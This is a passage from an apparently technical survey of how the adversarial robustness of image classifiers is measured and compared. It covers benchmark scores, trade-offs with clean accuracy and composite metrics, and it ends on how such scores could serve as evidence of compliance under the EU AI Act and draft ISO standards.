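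Larger networks and more training images, the methods behind the CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench, gave mixed results when Dai and colleagues trained networks against a measure of perceptual distance. The two smaller designs generally did better than the two larger ones. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average to 69.14, which they call the best result so far, but barely changed the worst case. However, they used attacks that needed less computation for this experiment than for the leaderboard, and warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

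### Common corruptions

Images can also be degraded without an attacker. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies common corruptions such as JPEG compression and contrast changes to the ImageNet test images at increasing strengths. Nobody searches for the most damaging version of each image, so the score measures performance on typical corrupted images.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared accuracy on ImageNet-C with accuracy under their own attacks, run with and without PGD optimisation. ImageNet-C accuracy correlated with accuracy under the unoptimised attacks. When PGD optimised the distortions, the pattern across networks looked more like the pattern for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Optimisation seems to matter more than the kind of distortion, since ImageNet-C and the attacks both include snow and JPEG artefacts.

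*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured corruption and adversarial robustness on 326 published ImageNet networks. Networks trained on a larger dataset generally did better on corrupted images, but among transformers the larger dataset lowered robustness to FGSM and PGD. Corruption scores therefore can't stand in for adversarial ones, since one may improve while the other declines.

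Hesse and colleagues also calculate their adversarial score differently from most papers. They take the geometric mean of FGSM and PGD accuracy and report it relative to clean accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with 32.7% accuracy under FGSM and 3.5% under 20-step PGD, would have a geometric mean of 10.7% before the adjustment for clean accuracy, about three times its accuracy under PGD. When Hesse and colleagues checked their measure against AutoAttack, they drew very similar conclusions about which training methods help, but their percentages aren't directly comparable with RobustBench scores.

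### Allowed changes that alter the true label

All these scores depend on the assumption that an attack doesn't change the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST by trying to change the correct label rather than the network's prediction. For each digit, their program found the nearest training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

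| ℓ∞ budget | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

With a perturbation limit of 0.4 per pixel, an attacker can raise a black background to 0.4 and lower a white stroke to 0.6, leaving a difference of only 0.2. People then read whatever faint digit the attacker has drawn.

This creates a problem for certificates. Tramèr and colleagues took a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4 and ran it on the 100 automated images. It gave the original label for 96 of them, roughly as expected from the proof, but agreed with the people on only 63. It agreed with them on 12% of the handmade images. The proof is correct, but for many of these images it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

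More robust networks did worse on this test. On the images at 0.4 whose label had changed, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a network trained with PGD at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues proved that although a better measure of distance would solve the problem, a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, images with the same label would always be closer together than images with different labels, so one could classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

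MNIST budgets are unusually large, and the effect is smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of the attacked test images invalid. Their three human labellers also saw the same images without the attack and were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked versions, so much of the confusion came from the attack and not from poor photographs. Some researchers have trained CIFAR-10 networks at 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker can blend one class into another at that budget, so high scores there may not be desirable.

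### The dispute over realistic attackers

Many critics object that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a small norm. Kang and colleagues argue this, citing a 2018 paper by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. Their example is online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. An advertiser needs the ad to stay readable but doesn't care whether any pixel changes by more than 4/255. The blocker's designers also can't train on the next kind of alteration, because they haven't seen it yet.

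Defenders of norm budgets, including Carlini and colleagues, reply that any robust classifier should at least pass the small-norm test, whether or not anyone would attack it that way. The argument holds if the budget is too small to change an image's correct label, which is a reasonable assumption for 4/255 on ImageNet but doubtful for 0.4 on MNIST.

That argument supports using the score as a pass mark, but researchers mostly try to maximise it, and on that use the evidence favours the critics. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails the minimum test completely and still beats the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 on six of the eight unforeseen attacks. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, raising the ℓ∞ score above a moderate level made networks less robust to other attacks on average. Failing a small-norm test can therefore rule out a claim of general robustness, but a higher score is weak evidence that a network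 will better resist an attacker who ignores the norm limit.

The newer benchmarks address only half of the objection. They drop the small-norm limit on pixel changes, but ImageNet-UA and most of the attacks in MultiRobustBench still assume that the attacker has full access to the network and its gradients. An advertiser trying to evade a commercial ad blocker may see only the blocker's decisions. To estimate the risk from such an attacker, a tester would need to limit the attacker's queries and knowledge as carefully as most papers now limit the size of the change.

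## What is lost when the results are reduced to one score

Even with an agreed threat model, a tester has two results to report, clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy, and testing more perturbation budgets or kinds of attack adds others. People choosing a network often want a single score. Combining the results requires deciding how much clean accuracy a point of adversarial accuracy is worth, and readers can rarely tell from the score what was decided.

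### Natural error and boundary error

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across a decision boundary. The 2024 record network on CIFAR-10, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, has a natural error of 6.32% and a boundary error of at least 19.97%. A network with 73.71% accuracy both with and without the attack would have the same adversarial accuracy, but its main problem would be classifying unaltered images.

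Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES around this split, with β setting the balance between the two errors. The table shows their results for different values of β with a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The attack was 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, so the boundary errors are lower limits.

| β | Clean | PGD | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 8.69% | 64.78% |
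| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 10.44% | 51.85% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 12.99% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 14.78% | 37.00% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 18.28% | 31.08% |

As β increases, each point of PGD accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raises PGD accuracy by 11.18, while raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 3.50 points and raises PGD accuracy by only 2.42. The PGD figures for small β may also be too high, since TRADES tends to be unstable there, as Li and colleagues found on CIFAR-100.

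### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some tasks there is a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, however much training data there is. Their task has one strong input and many weak ones, like the task that Tramèr and Boneh used to compare norms. The strong input matches the class 95% of the time, while the weak inputs together identify the class more than 99% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak input so that they all look as if they came from the other class.

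Let e₁ be a classifier's error rate on unaltered examples whose strong input is right, and e₂ its error rate on those whose strong input is wrong. Then:

clean error = 0.95e₁ + 0.05e₂

accuracy under this attack = 0.05e₁ + 0.95e₂

The second line holds because an attacked example with a correct strong input looks the same to the classifier as an unaltered example of the other class with a wrong strong input. The classifier gives both the same answer, so it is right on the attacked example only when it would be wrong on the unaltered one. If clean error is 1%, e₂ is at most 20% and accuracy under attack is at most 19%. If clean error is 4%, accuracy under attack is at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong input has 95% accuracy both on clean examples and under attack.

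The trade-off between accuracy and robustness in the task of Tsipras and colleagues may not apply to photographs. The classes in that task overlap, but *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that in four image datasets, images of different classes were much further apart than the usual perturbation budgets. If every two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can pick the class with the nearest example, and no change smaller than r will alter its answer.

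This proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists for such data, but it doesn't prove that training will find one. A gap between photographs also doesn't guarantee that people would give every image in it the expected label. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people often failed to recognise the original class after an attack with a budget of 8/255.

More data and larger networks have greatly reduced the clean accuracy lost to robust training. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained with TRADES, with β at 5, but used a far larger network and 300 million synthetic images. Their record network's clean accuracy is 12 points higher than that of the ResNet-18 in the last row of the table above. Its adversarial accuracy is 23 points higher, even though it was measured with AutoAttack, a harder test than the 20-step PGD used on the ResNet-18. Most of the small network's loss of clean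 accuracy was therefore unnecessary for robustness at that budget.

Robust networks still lose some clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* compares 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The middle column below gives the average difference in clean accuracy from an ordinary network of the same architecture, where a published figure exists. The last column compares the ten most robust networks with the best ordinary network of any architecture.

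| Dataset and budget | Same architecture | Ten most robust against best ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | −4.04 points (9 networks) | −5.70 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −7.92 points (41 networks) | −5.85 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | −8.52 points (30 networks) | −13.06 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −13.96 points (10 networks) | −21.21 points |

The published figures come from different training recipes, so the middle column doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of adversarial training. The differences are still large, and they are largest on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and far fewer images of each.

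Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy for a given design, but better designs and more data can improve both clean accuracy and adversarial robustness. Hesse and colleagues found that the two rose together across 326 ImageNet networks. When they compared 11 adversarially trained networks with ordinary counterparts, however, the adversarially trained networks averaged 74% clean accuracy and the ordinary ones 82%.

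### When the lower clean accuracy is worth it

Suppose model A has 95% clean accuracy and 0% adversarial accuracy, and model B has 85% and 55%. If a share q of the inputs come from an attacker, their overall accuracies are:

A: 95(1 − q)

B: 85(1 − q) + 55q

A and B are equally accurate when 10(1 − q) = 55q, which gives q = 10/65, or about 15%. With 5% of inputs attacked, A is right 90.25% of the time and B 83.5%. With 30% attacked, A is right 66.5% of the time and B 76%.

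The answer changes if some errors do more harm than others. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, B becomes the better choice once attacks exceed about 1.8% of inputs. B's extra errors on ordinary inputs might reasonably be acceptable to a bank reading cheques, but not to someone sorting holiday photographs.

The share q is also hard to predict, because it depends on the choice of model. Fraudsters who learn that every attack on A succeeds have a reason to attack it more often. B's 55% may be too high, since a stronger attack could lower it. The calculation still shows which assumptions must hold for B to be the better choice.

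The best β for a user depends on what share of the inputs comes from attackers. For the networks in the TRADES table, β = 0.2 gives a higher overall accuracy than β = 0.1 once attackers send more than about 14% of inputs, but β = 5 beats β = 2 only when they send more than about 59%.

### Ratio scores

Hesse and colleagues report their FGSM and PGD score relative to clean accuracy to make it depend less on clean accuracy. Written out, the score is:

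score = √( (FGSM accuracy / clean accuracy) × (PGD accuracy / clean accuracy) )

Suppose one classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 54 after it, and another labels 70 and 49 correctly. The ratio of accuracy after the attack to accuracy before it is 54/90 = 0.60 for the first and 49/70 = 0.70 for the second. The second classifier scores higher on this ratio although it labels fewer images correctly both before and after. A training method could even raise the ratio by making the network misclassify clean images that it would have misclassified under attack anyway.

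The geometric mean can also hide a network's weakness to PGD. A network that keeps 80% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and 5% under PGD scores 0.20, the same as a network that keeps 20% under both. An attacker who can use either method would choose PGD, and the first network would keep a quarter as much of its clean accuracy as the second.

Hesse and colleagues compared their score with accuracy under AutoAttack, which also appears to be relative to clean accuracy.

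| Networks | FGSM and PGD score | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (19 networks) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Improved recipe, 600 epochs (19 networks) | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial training (11 networks) | 0.52 | 0.68 |

By the first score, a long ordinary training run is almost as good as adversarial training, but it gives almost no protection against AutoAttack. The PGD attack must also have missed many adversarial examples. Even if FGSM had fooled those networks on no image, their PGD ratio would have to average at least 0.47², or 0.22, to produce the score of 0.47. Hesse and colleagues suggest that long training moves the decision boundaries away from the images, but the AutoAttack results make masked gradients a more likely explanation.

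The adversarially trained networks were more accurate under AutoAttack than under the weaker attack, which should not happen if both attacks had the same perturbation budget. The AutoAttack test probably used a smaller budget. If so, the long-trained networks' accuracy of 0.05 is an even worse result, because smaller perturbations were enough to cause it.

### Composite scores

Eniolade's Security Posture Score combines four properties of a clinical model, each scored from 0 to 1. Besides the FGSM test, it covers membership inference (whether an attacker can tell that a patient's record was in the training data), calibration (whether predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs) and the number of steps it takes to reach a decision boundary. The table shows two models that predict deaths in intensive care.

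| Component | Weight | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 35% | 0.767 | 0.324 |
| Membership inference | 25% | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 20% | 0.000 | 0.748 |
| Boundary steps | 20% | 0.232 | 0.416 |
| Total, out of 100 | | 55.60 | 59.60 |

The random forest has a higher security score than the logistic regression, although FGSM damages it far more. Most of its advantage comes from calibration, which can be valuable to a doctor but doesn't stop an attacker. Moving only four percentage points of weight from calibration to FGSM would put the logistic regression first. Eniolade took the weights from a consultation with clinical informatics practitioners, compliance specialists and machine-learning researchers, and notes that nobody has independently validated them.

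The FGSM component is one minus the fall in AUROC, which here is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. A model that FGSM reduces from perfect ranking (1.0) to guessing (0.5) therefore still scores 0.5. The test also uses only 100 of the 12,395 available patients. The gradients come from a logistic regression that stands in for the random forest. If the two models differ too much, the attack is effectively random noise and the score is too high, a possibility Eniolade acknowledges.

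Hesse and colleagues combine nine properties, including clean accuracy, calibration and size, into one score. To put the properties on a common scale, they express each as the number of standard deviations from the average network, then take a weighted mean. Adversarial robustness gets only one eighteenth of the weight. Yet when they replaced their FGSM and PGD score with AutoAttack, adversarially trained networks took all of the top five places, having held none before.

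Almost every ordinary network fails under AutoAttack, so the standard deviation fell from 0.11 to 0.03. A network with a score of 0.71 is now about 22 standard deviations above the average of 0.04. This is divided by 18 and adds about 1.2 to the network's total, while the totals of the top five are between 1.27 and 1.45. A component with a small official weight can therefore decide the ranking. Hesse and colleagues point out that users can change the weights, but users who see only the total cannot know that they should.

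### What one budget hides

Even a plain adversarial accuracy reduces a whole curve to one point. Suppose two networks have these accuracies at four budgets:

| Budget ε | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve | 95% | 80% | 55% | 20% |
| Flat curve | 85% | 74% | 62% | 45% |

The network with the steeper curve is more accurate at 2/255 and less accurate at 4/255. If accuracy falls linearly between the tested budgets, the curves cross at about 2.9/255. Someone who saw only the results at 2/255 would therefore choose a different network from someone who saw only the results at 8/255, and each choice would be correct for the budget tested.

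Which curve has the higher average depends on the range chosen, just as the earlier comparison depended on the budget. From 0 to 8/255, the flat curve averages 63.6% and the steep one 57.5%, but from 0 to 4/255 the steep curve is ahead, with 77.5% against 73.8%. Showing the whole curve is safer and needs only a few more runs of the same attack.

### Differences between classes

An adversarial accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 could mean 50% in every class, or 80% in five classes and 20% in the other five. In the second case, an attacker who can choose which object to disguise would pick one from the weaker five classes and succeed on 80% of attempts instead of 50%.

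Adversarial training seems to make networks perform less evenly across classes, even on clean images. Hesse and colleagues score class balance by subtracting the standard deviation across classes from one, separately for accuracy and confidence, and taking the geometric mean of the two results. The average score fell from 0.80 for ordinary networks to 0.78 for adversarially trained ones. If accuracy and confidence vary by the same amount, the standard deviation rose from about 20 to 22 percentage points. This change is small compared with the differences that already existed, and the score doesn't measure how unequal the classes are under attack. Testers can measure that by sorting their existing attack results by class.

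### Sampling error

A score also depends on which images happen to be in the test set. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.0 for 10,000. Results for single classes are less certain because each class has fewer images. A CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, which gives a margin of 3.1 points, but an ImageNet class has 50 validation images, which gives almost 14.

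When two networks are tested on the same images, the comparison can be more precise than these margins suggest, because the difference in accuracy depends only on the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 images under attack, only the second network misclassifies 40 and only the first misclassifies 20. The first network leads by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. If the tester had used two separate sets of 1,000 images, the margin would have been about 4.4 points, more than twice the lead. This calculation requires the result for each image, which is a good reason to publish more than the average.

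A larger test set does not correct the error caused by a weak attack. If PGD misses half of the adversarial examples, the measured accuracy overstates the classifier's robustness, and testing 10,000 images instead of 1,000 only makes that estimate more precise.

### Measuring distance instead of accuracy

Several alternatives replace the yes-or-no result at a fixed budget with a finer measurement. The oldest, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, is the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier on each input. The share of inputs for which this size is above ε is the accuracy at budget ε, so one set of measurements gives the accuracy at every budget.

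A contest at NeurIPS 2018 ranked about 2,000 submissions this way. Entrants defended networks on Tiny ImageNet against the five best attacks from another part of the contest, which used only the predicted labels. Zhang and colleagues won with a mean ℓ2 distance 11.41% larger than the runner-up's. But a few large distances can raise the mean even when most images fail at small ones. If nine images fail at a distance of 0.1 and one at 10, the mean is 1.09, slightly better than for a network on which all ten fail at 1. An attack may also miss the smallest change that works, so a poor attack makes the distance look larger than it is.

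*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) proposes adversarial hypervolume, which also takes the network's confidence into account. For each size of change, an attack searches for the altered image that most lowers confidence in the right answer. Plotting confidence against size gives the adversarial frontier, and the hypervolume summarises how well confidence holds up along it. Two networks that first fail on an image at 4/255 have the same adversarial accuracy on it at every size of change, even if one stays confident until just before that point and the other loses confidence steadily.

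This difference may not matter to anyone who relies only on the predicted label. Confidence is also easy to change without changing robustness, because rescaling the class scores changes the confidence but not the labels.

### Counting adversarial examples

In 2022, Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj proposed adversarial sparsity, which measures how rare successful changes are within the budget. The tester limits the attack to changes near a randomly chosen direction and widens that range until the attack works. The wider the range has to be, the sparser the adversarial examples are. The measure distinguished defences that did nothing from defences that made attacks harder to find, although strong attacks broke both. It also detected improvements from ordinary data augmentation that adversarial accuracy missed. But a white-box attacker can search in any direction and needs only one successful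 change, so high sparsity does not protect a classifier once a good attack exists.

Probabilistic robustness tolerates a small share of failures. An input passes if the classifier is right on, say, 99% of random changes within the budget. Alexander Robey and colleagues argued in 2022 that requiring correctness on every change is too conservative for many uses. They trained networks for this weaker goal and found a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness, with much less computation than adversarial training. The measure is also easy to estimate. If 300 random changes to an image all leave the label correct, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes would fool the network.

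A probabilistic measure makes sense for camera noise and other accidents, but it is a very poor guide to robustness against an attacker, who doesn't choose changes at random. The small MNIST network that failed completely in the 2013 experiments still classified most images correctly under much larger random noise, so it could score very well on such a measure.

### The CLEVER score

The CLEVER score, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates a safe distance without running an attack. As with Lipschitz networks, if the true class's score leads by 2 and the lead can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the label. This maximum rate is hard to compute for a large network, so CLEVER measures the gradient's size at many random points around the image, keeps the largest value from each batch, and estimates the true maximum using extreme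 value theory, the statistics of maxima.

CLEVER scores broadly agreed with the distances that strong attacks found. However, Ian Goodfellow pointed out later that year that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the safe distance. If a network first rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, as with thermometer encoding, the gradient is zero at nearly every random point. CLEVER's estimate of the safe distance is then enormous, although a tiny change to the image may alter the label.

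Weng's group responded with a version of CLEVER that uses BPDA. This handles rounding if the tester knows about it, but random sampling can still miss a small steep region that nobody has noticed. CLEVER therefore estimates a lower bound but doesn't certify it, and a high score should be checked for masked gradients in the same way as a high PGD accuracy.

### The case for keeping one number

Supporters of a single score have good arguments. Anyone can understand "73.71% of images survive AutoAttack at 8/255", and anyone with the network can repeat the test. A fixed score lets researchers compare work from different years and gives them a target. The CIFAR-10 record has risen by almost 30 points since 2017. If researchers could choose among distance, sparsity and hypervolume for each paper, many would choose whichever made their own method look best.

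*VanillaBench*, by contrast, does not combine clean and adversarial accuracy, on the grounds that "any scalarization hides information". This is true, but a user who has to pick one network must weigh the two somehow. Someone who can estimate well how often attacks will occur and how much harm each mistake does can calculate a sensible score for their own case. A benchmark can't calculate one score that suits all its users, because they face different attackers.

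For a public ranking, adversarial accuracy at a stated budget is the best of these scores. It counts correct answers, so unlike a ratio or a composite, it can't rise when the network classifies fewer attacked images correctly. The ranking should still include clean accuracy, because the tester has already measured it and readers need it to do the calculation for models A and B.

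## Robustness scores as evidence of compliance

Researchers use adversarial accuracy mainly to compare networks, but a regulator has to decide whether a particular system is robust enough to use. In the EU, the AI Act makes this a legal matter for high-risk systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan, and safety components in transport. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri et al., 2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

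### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If it keeps learning after release, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data. In the instructions for use, the provider must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

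Adversarial examples fall under the cybersecurity requirements. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err and against tampering with the training data. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so the provider is expected to do more for a system that people have reason to attack.

The article sets no metric or threshold for robustness. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act itself acknowledges the lack of measurement methods and leaves the Commission to develop them with others. One provider could argue that 60% adversarial accuracy is appropriate for its system and another that 95% is, and nothing in the article would settle either claim.

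Most of the rules for high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

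Some providers may check their own systems, while others need an assessment by an outside body. In a self-assessment, the company that wants to sell the system also chooses the test, runs it and judges the result. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches each of the Act's requirements with ways of verifying it. The only method it lists for robustness to attacks is red teaming, in which the assessor examines whether anyone has tested the system adversarially, so a provider that has run FGSM once could answer yes.

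### The standards so far

The Act relies on harmonised standards to fill in the detail. These are European technical standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal, and a system that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason for postponing the rules.

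By October 2026, the EU had cited one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es) identifies it as EN 18286:2026. It covers how a provider organises its work, not how well a model resists attack. The table lists it with the documents on robustness and cybersecurity ("prEN" marks a European draft).

| Document | Subject | Status |
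|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Harmonised, October 2026 |
| prEN 18229, Part 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Still a draft in December 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Overview of robustness tests for neural networks | European technical report |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | International standard, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods | International draft, December 2025 |

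A provider gains no legal protection by following ISO/IEC 24029-1. Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard because the European bodies have adopted it, but adoption alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

Until the European drafts are finished, providers have to rely on guidance without legal force. In its 2025 guide *Companies developing compliance with requirements*, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, asks them to document their robustness metrics and thresholds and explain how to interpret them. One example in the guide is a system that flags false complaints. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false complaints and randomly changes 5% of the words in each, to check that small differences in wording don't alter the answer. Random changes are a reasonable test for accidental variation, but someone trying to get a false complaint accepted would choose the words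 carefully. AESIA also warns that such results hold only near the tested samples, and suggests testing as many as possible.

The American draft taxonomy by Hamin and co-authors, by contrast, is meant to give other standards and practice guides a common language (NIST, 2026). It focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own. A shared vocabulary makes it easier to say which attack a provider ran, but it does not specify the attack's settings or the score needed to pass.

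### The draft ISO method

The ISO/IEC (2025) draft of Part 3 comes closest to a procedure for using scores such as PGD accuracy. The developer first describes where the system will operate and which perturbations it should withstand. Testers then measure the effect of each perturbation on its own where possible, and the effect of meaningful combinations. The system counts as robust if its performance falls by less than a threshold or, in another version of the test, if the share of failed test cases is below a threshold.

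Developers must set the threshold before the assessment and justify it by the task, the context and existing good practice. The draft gives no threshold values. It allows a developer who set no threshold at the start of the project to choose one later, taking the system's baseline performance into account. A developer who has already tried the attack informally could then pick a threshold the system is certain to meet.

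The draft advises against using a pass mark on its own for two methods. One estimates the smallest change that could fool the network, much as CLEVER does, and the other measures the curvature of the network's outputs. The draft says both should be used only to compare models, which is sensible because masked gradients can make CLEVER's estimates badly wrong.

The draft is less careful about confidence, treating low entropy (high confidence) across all predictions as a sign of robustness. But rescaling the class scores can raise confidence without changing any predicted label, and extreme confidence can stall PGD, so low entropy may be a reason to suspect a high robustness score.

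The two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness defines the measure as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation and lists FGSM and PGD among the possible methods. It doesn't rank the two attacks, set a number of steps or restarts, or require an attack designed for the system. A provider that runs only FGSM would satisfy the clause as written, even though its single gradient step can miss most of a network's adversarial examples.

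### A filing of "94% clean, 81% under FGSM at 2/255"

Suppose a provider files this line for a classifier that checks camera images from a road tunnel and alerts operators to stopped vehicles and smoke. If the provider ran the test correctly, one gradient step made the classifier mislabel at least 13% of the test images. Its robust accuracy on the full test set is therefore at most 81% at 2/255 and at any larger budget in the same norm.

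This evidence alone is enough for a regulator to reject the system if the requirement is 85%, but not to approve it if the requirement is 75%. The filing gives no lower limit, so the true figure could be 80% or zero. Some networks trained on FGSM images have kept more than 90% accuracy under FGSM but had 0% under PGD.

The provider can hardly object to the compute a stronger test needs. PGD with 100 steps and five restarts takes 500 gradients per image, or five million for 10,000 images, about as many as 100 passes through a training set of 50,000 images. An adaptive attack takes more skilled work, and even that would only lower the upper limit on robust accuracy. If the regulator needs a guarantee, the provider has to supply certified accuracy instead.

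The filing also leaves out how the errors are distributed. Suppose 90% of the test images show a clear road and 10% show an incident. The classifier could label every clear road correctly, miss six out of ten incidents, and still have a clean accuracy of 94%. The 81% of images it classifies correctly under attack could all be clear roads, with every incident missed. For a tunnel operator, a missed fire matters far more than a false alarm, so the two kinds of error need separate figures.

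Even a simple limit of 15% is ambiguous if the measure isn't specified. Accuracy drops by 13 points, the attack success rate is about 14% (13 out of 94), and the misclassification rate under attack is 19%. The system would pass a 15% limit on the drop in accuracy but fail a 15% limit on the misclassification rate, and the ISO draft describes both measures.

The filing also doesn't give the number of images. With 500 independent images, the 95% margin of error on the 81% is about 3.4 points, and with 10,000 it is 0.8 points. But images from a tunnel camera are rarely independent, since consecutive frames show nearly the same scene and the classifier tends to misclassify them together. Ten thousand frames from 50 incidents may provide little more information than 50 independent images.

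A budget of 2/255 covers only tiny changes to pixel values, and a different budget or norm can change the ranking of two networks. A real attacker would probably make other kinds of changes. Someone with access to the camera feed could replace it with a recording of an empty road, which adversarial robustness would not prevent. Someone without access has to change the scene, perhaps by shining a light at the camera, which alters some pixels by much more than 2/255. Ordinary glare and dirt on the lens can do the same.

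The rest of the system can reduce the harm or add to it. An operator watching the feed may notice smoke that the classifier misses. But if the system sounds an alarm only after five detections in a row, which prevents some false alarms, an attacker needs to spoil only one image in every five to prevent an alarm. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that failures can come from such interactions between components, so an auditor can't assume that testing the model alone is enough. They also want audits to cover components that other companies supply and to state how limited access to those components restricts the conclusion.

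Later changes can make the score outdated even if nobody retrains the network. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, describe a chatbot that answered questions by searching a collection of documents. Over six weeks and three rebuilds of that collection, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. They argue that such a change may not count as the "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment under the Act. In the tunnel, new cameras or lamps could have a similar effect. Under the ISO draft, developers should also check what happens when they move a network to hardware with different numerical precision.

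The biggest problem may be the provider's incentive to report only its best score. Suppose a provider measured its classifier's accuracy as 81% under FGSM, 64% under PGD and 58% under AutoAttack. It could file only the FGSM figure, and the filing would be accurate. It could also raise the score by choosing a smaller perturbation budget or an easier set of images. Requiring providers to report every test they run would stop them from hiding bad results, but it would also give them a reason not to run the stronger attacks. A regulator can avoid this by specifying in advance the minimum attack that providers must run, or by having an independent assessor run it.

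### Who should choose the test and the threshold

Tamponi and colleagues want standards that depend on context. They distinguish between what must stay stable, such as a detection rate, and the changes it must withstand. The use case, the data and the type of model determine which tests are relevant.

They illustrate this with two published classifiers of medical images. One detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it with six attacks, including FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, at three strengths each. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen. The main concern was a change of population, which adversarial accuracy would have revealed little about, so they also tested it on American images.

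Under the proposal, general standards would set the terms and principles, and standards for each domain would list the likely perturbations. A shared repository would contain recommended tests and be updated as new methods appear.

Critics can object that writing separate documents for medicine, transport and hiring would take too long, since the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines. Tamponi and colleagues answer that experts could update the repository without waiting for a formal revision. They also note that the Commission's original request asked for specifications for particular uses where relevant.

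That removes some of the delay, but the repository's newest suggestions would only be advisory, and providers could still pick the easiest option on the list. The budget and the pass mark also depend on context more than the choice of attack does. PGD usually finds more adversarial examples than FGSM, whether the images show kidneys or tunnels. A general standard could therefore require strong attacks on image classifiers now and leave the rest to each domain.

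Paul and Nandy would let each provider declare its own threshold, provided that it records how it arrived at the number:

threshold = the larger of (floor) and (baseline − tolerance)

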